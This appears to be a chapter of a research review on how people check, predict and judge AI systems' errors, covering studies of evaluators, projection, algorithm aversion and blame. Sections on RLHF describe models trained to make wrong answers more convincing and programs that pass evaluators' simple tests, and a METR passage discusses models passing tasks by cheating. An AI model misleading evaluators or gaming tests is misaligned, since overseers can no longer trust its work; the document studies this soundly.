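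Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed an error somewhere else. They checked what was easy to check, like the programmers who reran the supplied example. They could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some benefit of the new interface. People who use an agent to save time would probably redo the task less often.

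### Training on human approval

Errors may also be hard to notice because of how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the reward model learns to rate those answers highly. Training can then make the first model's wrong answers more convincing without making more of its answers correct.

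Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program a model wrote, and could write their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

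Training made the models' outputs more popular with evaluators but barely more correct. The evaluators also recognised fewer of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators recognised | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on similar questions | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

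These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each story question had only one wrong answer, so the evaluators were judging different arguments for the same mistake. They also worked at least as hard after the model's training as before, using the full three minutes on the stories in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

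Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. Training in this study favoured the kind of defect that general checks don't catch. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

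In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge how the researchers trained the models. They say the reward model never saw the story and so could not tell whether an answer was right. The model in training saw only the opening of each story. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the openings with the full stories, it judged that more than 86% of the openings lacked enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can only guess and argue well. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

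Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the stories with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave both models the full story, and had the trained model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original result was fragile.

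However, they did not repeat the part with human evaluators. If a model's arguments grew more convincing while its accuracy stayed the same, it would still mislead people, but this would not count as a failure by their measure. They also reran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the agent saw a shortened problem in about a third of cases, which is a smaller flaw than hiding most of the story.

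The evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, and the challenge doesn't alter that. But it casts doubt on whether the kind of training developers normally use would have the same effect, at least for questions a model has the information to answer. Chandna and colleagues think the danger is plausible, but that the original paper probably overstates its size. The programming result is the most relevant to coding agents, because it depends less on the missing text and more on the weak tests. A developer who rewards a model for passing simple tests could expect similar trouble, whether people or programs run the tests.

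### What expertise adds

Skill at the task seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough, but they support the idea that losing a skill would make someone a worse reviewer.

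*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which experts rejected an AI agent's work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and the freedom to run its own experiments. It did all the engineering without help and wrote a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

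One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The other, David Africa, found the choice of experiments bizarre. Both complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

Unlike the reviewers in the other experiments, these experts had spent months on the same question, so they already knew which approaches were promising and what a good answer might look like. This knowledge makes it easier to work out which test would expose a flaw. However, the experts may be too hard on an approach that differs from their own.

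The AI reviewers that the agent consulted while it worked raised many of the same objections as the experts, including that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing works. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts rejected the papers outright. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agent responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. The experts may therefore have added a judgement of which faults were fatal.

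Kirgis and colleagues did not test this directly, because nobody with less expertise reviewed the papers. The result is also weak evidence about silent failures, because the papers were badly written and over the page limit, and the reviewers knew that an AI had produced them. Both reviewers were also co-authors of the experiment. Since the set contained no sound papers, a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. A better test would mix flawed papers with sound ones, hide who wrote them, and compare reviews by people who had worked on the question with reviews by equally skilled people who hadn't.

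If it turns out to matter most that reviewers have worked on the question themselves, that will be hard to arrange, because people usually give a task to an agent to avoid doing it themselves.

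## Experiments on how people predict what an AI can do

Nobody can check everything an AI system produces, so people have to guess where it is likely to go wrong. They give it the tasks they expect it to do well, and check least closely the results they expect to be right. If they guess badly, they may miss a failure because they weren't looking for it.

People know a lot about what other people find hard, but this knowledge can mislead them about AI. ChatGPT once passed an exam from a business-school course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a mistake nobody would expect from a person who could pass that exam. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use these examples in *Human Learning about AI* to introduce human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI.

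### A model of ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux start from a model that examiners use to score tests. It gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. In one common version, the chance of a right answer is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A candidate whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and the chance rises the further ability exceeds difficulty. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability −1). On an easy task (difficulty −2), a strong agent fails 1.8% of the time and a weak one 26.9%. Because weak agents fail such tasks about 15 times as often, one failure lowers the chance that the agent is strong from 50% to 6%. On a hard task (difficulty 2), a strong agent fails 50% of the time and a weak one 95%, so one failure lowers that chance only to 34%.

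| What the agent did | Chance that it is strong | Expected success on a medium task (difficulty 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 57% |
| Failed an easy task | 6% | 31% |
| Failed a hard task | 34% | 48% |
| Solved an easy task | 57% | 62% |
| Solved a hard task | 91% | 83% |

This reasoning is sound as long as the agent's success depends on how hard people find the task. If a strong AI solves 80% of tasks and a weak one 40%, however hard people find them, any failure lowers the chance that the AI is strong to 25%. Someone who judges by how hard people find the task will put that chance at 6% after the AI fails an easy task, and so write off a system that may well be good. After it fails a hard task, they will put the chance at 34%, which is too forgiving.

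Projection can also be partial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formula, the difficulty that a person expects an AI to have with a task is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. They show that a person could arrive at this formula by reasoning well from poor information. The person starts from how hard the task is for people, gets a vague impression of how hard it is for the AI, and gives the impression less weight the vaguer it is. For this reason they decline to call projection an error or a bias. Someone who knows little about a system has to start somewhere.

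### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict how well the AI would do. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and the average adult got 67%. ChatGPT failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

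Other participants then tried to solve ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had solved them. The researchers paid for accurate estimates and never mentioned the problems' difficulty.

People expected ChatGPT to succeed on about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but its actual success rate hardly varied, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. When the share of people who got a problem wrong rose by 10 percentage points, the estimated success rate fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person.

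The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected. It could also mean that they thought machines were good at mathematics in general, which would make the slope gentler because a very able candidate does well on easy and hard questions alike. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the estimates for ChatGPT with those of the most optimistic tenth of people who had judged a human, and found almost the same slope. This suggests that high expectations explain at least part of the difference.

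Next, each participant estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT (or the person) had solved a different problem, and revised the estimate. As the model predicts, estimates rose more after success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. In the researchers' regression for ChatGPT, the first difference was about 13 percentage points and the second only about 5.

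Failures may have had only a small effect because participants were always predicting the AI's performance on a hard problem. A failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one, which would partly cancel the effect of projection. The experiment can't separate these two influences because nobody predicted performance on an easy problem after seeing a failure.

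ChatGPT's scores from 2023 are out of date, but the experiment was about people's expectations. A leading model of 2026 would probably solve nearly all these school problems, so anyone who still expects an AI to do worse on the harder ones would underestimate it there and be roughly right about the easy ones.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that under full projection, experience may not soon correct a mistaken belief about what an AI can do. Someone who sees an AI beat people at one kind of task concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them at the other kind too. In their model, such a person never settles on using AI for some tasks and people for the rest, even when that is the best arrangement. Giving the AI no tasks is always a stable outcome, because a person who never uses it sees no evidence that it is good.

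The researchers tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then made one final decision about who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

Half of the participants interacted with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others interacted with a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to humans.

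| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Making the AI seem less human thus led to better decisions. It also lowered people's expectations of the AI, which alone could have made them less willing to give it everything. But the difference in the first row remained when the researchers adjusted for those expectations. In the black-box group, people's final estimates for the two kinds of problem were unrelated, as expected if they had stopped assuming that success at one implied success at the other.

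The improvement in the second row is less certain. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the black box everything less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of these people had misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they repeated the experiment with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". The 55% and 73% come from this second, smaller sample.

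More than half the participants divided the work even with Morgan, which nobody who projects fully would do under the model. Many of those who gave the AI every problem may also have been misled by chance rather than confused. If someone tried the person and the AI on 15 easy problems each, the AI would do at least as well about three times in ten by chance. The mistake also made little difference to the score, since using the AI for all 20 final problems would yield 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division. But chance and low stakes affected both groups equally, so they don't explain why the human-like presentation made the mistake more common.

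### Wrong answers that no person would give

Projection can involve features other than difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field test with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a set of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest one. Staff have vetted every answer, so when Dewey makes a mistake, it usually gives good advice on a different question from the one the parent asked.

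Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another discusses brands of baby food. A person might misread the question and give the first answer, but would be very unlikely to give the second. For software that matches texts by its own measure of similarity, the second mistake doesn't necessarily indicate lower quality than the first.

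The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which parents rated both answers to a question as equally useless, but one answer was a more understandable mistake. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Some participants saw the more understandable mistakes, and the others saw the stranger ones. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further among those who saw the stranger mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the stranger mistakes (about 6 people) had used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15 people).

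Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the parents who lost interest were probably passing up a good service. But they had little way of knowing this, and a parent who doesn't know how the matching works might reasonably take an answer about baby food as a sign that something is badly wrong. The experiment also didn't include a human adviser who made the same mistakes, so it can't show whether parents judged the chatbot as they would have judged a person.

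### From one answer to the next

Parents using Dewey had to judge one service for one purpose, but a general language model can attempt almost anything, so its users must also decide how far a success in one subject carries over to others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that these judgements can lead a more capable model to perform worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it.

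In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are split evenly among them, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

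To find out how people infer what an AI can do from its answers, Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux think this is because people see skill at mathematics as related to skill at physics but not to skill at literature. To collect more cases where people did change their estimate, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs would have that effect, and used it to choose most of the later questions. The 18,972 judgements they collected therefore show how people generalise from one question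 to another, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

The small model could predict when people would change their estimates, so people's inferences follow a pattern. Vafa and colleagues used this pattern to work out which questions people would entrust to various language models after a short exchange. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes were serious, the largest ones, such as GPT-4, could do worse because their good answers made people too confident about their other answers. These results were calculated from a model of people's beliefs, and nobody in the study handed over real work. GPT-4 has long been out of date, but the same overconfidence can arise with any system that is impressive at some tasks and unreliable at similar ones.

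### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A user who can't predict where an AI will fail might still recognise a doubtful answer on seeing it. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and it tends to be right more often when its chosen answer has a high probability, but users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches people. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

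The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities ranked the pair correctly 75% to 78% of the time, and people's estimates did so 59% to 60% of the time. People did only slightly better than chance, even though the models' probabilities contained much of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

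People also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. The choice of questions weakens this finding. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the selected questions right, so even someone who knew how well these models usually performed would have been overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

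A second experiment varied the explanations. People believed an answer more when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" did lower their estimates of whether an answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

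Even so, participants' answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. An honest expression of doubt can help a person see that an answer needs checking, but the person still needs another way to find the right one.

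### Predicting what an AI will choose

Some decisions that people hand to an AI, such as how much of their savings to risk, have no right answer. To delegate these well, people have to predict what the AI will prefer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about money and then to predict the average choice of the chatbot GPT-4o when acting for a human user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

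| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate.)

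The average prediction was always much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. In eight of the nine problems, it was between the two, but only 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to the AI's choice. In the betting problem, it differed from the human average in the direction away from the AI's choice.

People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The same thing happened in a giving game they had not played before, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of AI projected themselves onto it no less and made no better predictions.

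He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict what fellow participants would choose. These predictors projected their own preferences about as strongly, so people seem to do this whoever or whatever they are predicting. But their average predictions were much more accurate. In the first giving game, for example, they predicted an average gift of 24 tokens, when the actual average was 20. Assuming that others are like oneself works reasonably well for predicting a group of people, but badly for predicting a system that differs from nearly all of them.

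GPT-4o answered without reasoning first and had no information about the person it was choosing for. A newer model with a memory of its user might make choices closer to the user's own. He and colleagues accept that the gap between AI and average human choices may close, but they expect self-projection to persist, because people with different preferences can't all predict one system's answer correctly.

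They also show that a partial improvement in an AI could harm its user by making the AI seem good enough to rely on when it isn't. Suppose that the loss from a decision is the square of its error, and that a person who makes a standard choice without studying the problem loses 1 on average. An AI's choices are off by 2.1, but its user thinks they are off by only half that, and so expects to lose 1.1 by delegating. The user therefore keeps the decision. If the AI improves so that its choices are off by 1.9, the user expects to lose only 0.9 and delegates any decision that would take more effort than that to study, but actually loses 3.6 each time.

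### How safe are the easy tasks?

In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, how hard people found a problem did not predict how well the AI did on it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) did find a link between human expectations and AI performance. It tested successive language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and the models did better on the tasks that people expected to be easier. But the models were not completely reliable even on the easiest tasks. Newer models were also less likely than early ones to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which people often failed to spot.

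Human projection is therefore partly right for many tasks. But an AI that is usually right on easy tasks can still get some of them wrong. People who assume easy tasks are safe will concentrate their checks on the hard ones and miss the errors they could most easily have caught.

People may also hand over more easy work than they realise. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often they actually used it. Almost nobody expected to use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day it would be two days after Monday. The difference between prediction and behaviour was statistically significant for 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones.

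The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now out of date. Some evidence on current models comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve without special training. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

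In 2026, people could still manage some tasks that leading models could not, but anyone who learned in March which tasks these were would have been badly out of date six months later. The scores don't measure how often a current model makes mistakes on easy everyday tasks, such as copying a date into a form. Measuring that would require repeating Zhou and colleagues' tests with current models and enough easy questions to detect errors that have become rare.

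### Human yardsticks in formal tests

Formal tests are meant to replace guesses about AI with measurements, but many of them also use human performance as the standard. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) warns that a difference in scores need not mean a difference in ability. Performance is what a system does on a particular test, while competence is what it is capable of, which poor test conditions can hide. For example, a child may know the answer to a question but get it wrong because the question contains an unfamiliar word.

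Firestone's point applies whether a comparison favors people or machines. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, while people see nothing unusual. But the human eye can't detect some of these changes, so people may avoid the error only because their vision is less sharp, not because they understand pictures better. A fair test would give people and programs similar limits, or adapt the task to each.

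Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ in the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and passes its actions back. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

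The standard harness may have kept the model from showing competence it already had, or OpenAI's features may have made up for something the model lacked, as a notebook does for someone with a poor memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, which is sensible because every model then faces the same conditions. But someone choosing an AI teammate will depend on both the model and the software around it. If their software resembles neither harness, they can't use either score to predict how the teammate will perform.

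AI performance can also be judged by how long people take to do the same tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. METR's method resembles the ability model, with human working time as the difficulty and the time horizon as the ability.

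A long horizon can therefore lead people to make the same mistake as before, assuming that the model will succeed at every shorter task. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, and difficulty in the formula above rises by 1 each time the human working time doubles. The model would then fail one in 20 one-hour tasks. If some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to human working time, it would fail those more often, and people could not tell this from the horizon alone.

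The horizon also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and it considered none of them robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating. Its 50% time horizon is below eight hours by the first method and above eight hours by the other two.

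The first method is the most useful for someone who has to rely on the work. A program that passes its test by cheating looks finished, so it fails silently for the person who receives it. Counting it as a success would make the model seem most dependable where its errors are hardest to notice.

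## Experiments and surveys on how people judge AI errors against human errors

Some experiments have found that people judge an error more harshly when a machine makes it than when a person does, some that they judge it more mildly, and some that it makes no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters asked different questions. Deciding whether to use a system again depends on how well people expect it to work, while blame concerns something that has already happened. A driver can stop using a navigation app that sent them into a traffic jam without thinking that the app deserves blame. People's judgements also depend on whether they have already seen the system fail.

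### Preferring a machine's advice

Before they have seen any errors, people often prefer machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They measured the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds" and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which counts as giving it a weight of 50%. All participants in a task got the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

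| Task | Weight on "algorithm's" advice | Weight on "people's" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' places in the chart | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 38% | 26% |

The result surprised specialists. The 119 researchers who predicted the outcome of the third task expected people to give more weight to human advice, by an average of 14 percentage points.

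In the song task, participants learned either that 275 people had made the forecast or simply that "an algorithm" had. They could reasonably have supposed that the algorithm used better data, so the extra weight they gave its forecast doesn't prove that people prefer an algorithm's advice to that of equally well-informed people.

In another experiment, participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% when the person was another participant, but only 66% when it was themselves. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement, which would also make people ignore a human adviser.

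Experts gave advice less weight than ordinary participants did. Seventy American national security professionals largely discounted advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the "algorithm's" advice. That comparison rests on only three events, and the advised probability for one of them was 12% even though it then happened, so ignoring advice isn't always a mistake.

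These experiments also reflect a particular idea of what an algorithm is. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer (42%) described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People may not give the same credit to an AI agent that writes prose and holds conversations. Also, nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

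Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how seeing mistakes affects people's choice between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In five experiments, more than 2,300 people forecast either business students' performance or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger. Before choosing, participants saw how earlier forecasts had turned out for the model, the human, both or neither.

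The model did better than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's results did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments the difference could have been due to chance. The choice cost them little money. In the first experiment, the model would have earned an average of $1.78 over ten forecasts, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts.

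Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. Participants' confidence ratings support this, since confidence in the model fell in all four experiments after people saw its results, while confidence in the human clearly fell in only one. But in the largest experiment, participants also estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right, and those estimates suggest the opposite.

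| Exact forecasts expected, out of 50 | By people who had seen no results | By people who had seen that forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| The participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People's expectations of themselves and of the model both fell by half, and they still expected the model to do better.

Expected accuracy doesn't fully explain their choices either. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. They may have hoped that the human would improve, since they rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Improvement would have been a poor reason to choose the human in the airline experiments, where the bonus depended on a single forecast. Still, a later experiment by Berger and colleagues suggests that beliefs about learning matter. According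 to a summary in Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn.

The two lines of research are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that the participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People may therefore start by favouring the machine and turn against it after it errs. However, Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

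The forecasting errors in these experiments differed only in size, but an AI teammate's errors also differ in kind. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study, for example, lost more faith in a chatbot after strange mistakes than after understandable ones that were just as useless. An experiment that varies only the size of the error doesn't test how the kind of error affects people's judgement.

### The expectation of perfection

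One explanation for why people turn against machines is the perfect-automation expectation, the belief that a machine either works without error or is broken. Researchers often trace the idea to Dzindolet and colleagues, who also found in experiments that people relied more on human judgement after seeing an automated aid err.

Such a belief can make one error greatly change your judgement. Suppose you think a machine has a 90% chance of being sound, with an error rate of 1%, and a 10% chance of being broken, with an error rate of 50%. You also think a colleague has a 90% chance of being careful, with an error rate of 5%, and a 10% chance of being careless, with an error rate of 14%. You then see each make one mistake.

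| | Machine | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate before the mistake | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Chance of being broken or careless after it | 85% | 24% |
| Expected error rate after the mistake | 42.5% | 7.1% |

If you assume that machines are either sound or broken, you have good reason to avoid a machine after one mistake and keep a colleague who made the same mistake, even if you expected the same number of errors from both. The reasoning is valid, so this reaction is wrong only if the assumption is false. The assumption suits a pocket calculator but not a language model, which can be useful and still make occasional mistakes.

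The forecasting experiments only partly support this explanation. Before seeing any results, people expected the model to rank 61% of the states exactly right, which was far too optimistic but well short of perfect. Some people who had seen the model err still expected it to make more exact forecasts than they would. Of these, 55% chose the model, compared with 63% of those who had the same expectation but had not seen it perform.

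If people do hold this belief, they would check the machine's work too little at first and reject too much of it later. In the example, they have no special reason to watch the machine until they see it make an error, and afterwards they may throw away good work. A system whose errors go unnoticed could therefore keep the trust that a more reliable system loses through a few obvious mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly expect people to be more willing to use an algorithm when they cannot see its errors.

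### From one system to another

People who lose faith in one system may also lose faith in others. Longoni and colleagues tested this with news stories about public services. In one, the state of Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision (as in the real case), and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong.

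The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two similar experiments, one with people who had trained or worked in technology, found gaps of about the same size. But everyone in these experiments had read about a failure, so the gap could simply mean that people expect algorithms to make more mistakes in general.

To reduce this problem, the researchers told 502 other people that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, and then described a failure by an algorithm or a person. The gap was still 0.67 points. Participants also thought that algorithms resembled each other more than employees did, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Participants' knowledge of AI made no difference. In another experiment, the researchers told people that the algorithms had little in common, and the gap disappeared.

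Longoni and colleagues regard this as overgeneralising, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers. They are probably right about such systems. But many AI products now run on the same few language models, and two agents built on one model are likely to share its weaknesses. One agent's failure is therefore good evidence about the other, while a clerk's carelessness in Arkansas is weak evidence about a clerk in Kentucky. To generalise correctly, people would need to know which model each product uses, and they may not be able to tell from the product's name.

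### Blame when a car hits a pedestrian

The experiments described so far asked people to predict performance. When researchers ask about blame instead, people often blame machines less than humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories about cars with a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. For machines, the researchers averaged the ratings for the car and the company that made it.

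In some stories, the main driver was steering safely and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the backup, and the amount of blame did not differ significantly between human and machine backups.

In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both were at fault. Here people blamed the machine less than the human.

| Who was in control | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the machine |
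|---|---|---|
| Human driving, machine as backup | 73 | 49 |
| Machine driving, human as backup | 70 | 60 |
| Machine driving alone | n/a | 76 |

(The figures for the human follow from the regression that Awad and colleagues report. People also put some blame on the passenger of a car that drove itself.)

The second row matters most for people who supervise AI systems. The machine was driving and the human only had to watch it, but the human still got more blame. The machine also got less blame than a machine driving alone. Having two drivers to share the blame doesn't fully explain this difference, because in an earlier experiment with the same kind of story, a machine driver got an average rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human.

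Awad and colleagues tested whether people blamed the machine less because they thought it was less competent, but participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. The difference in blame disappeared in a third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The reduced blame for machines therefore seems to depend on the situation, and may not extend to every case where both err.

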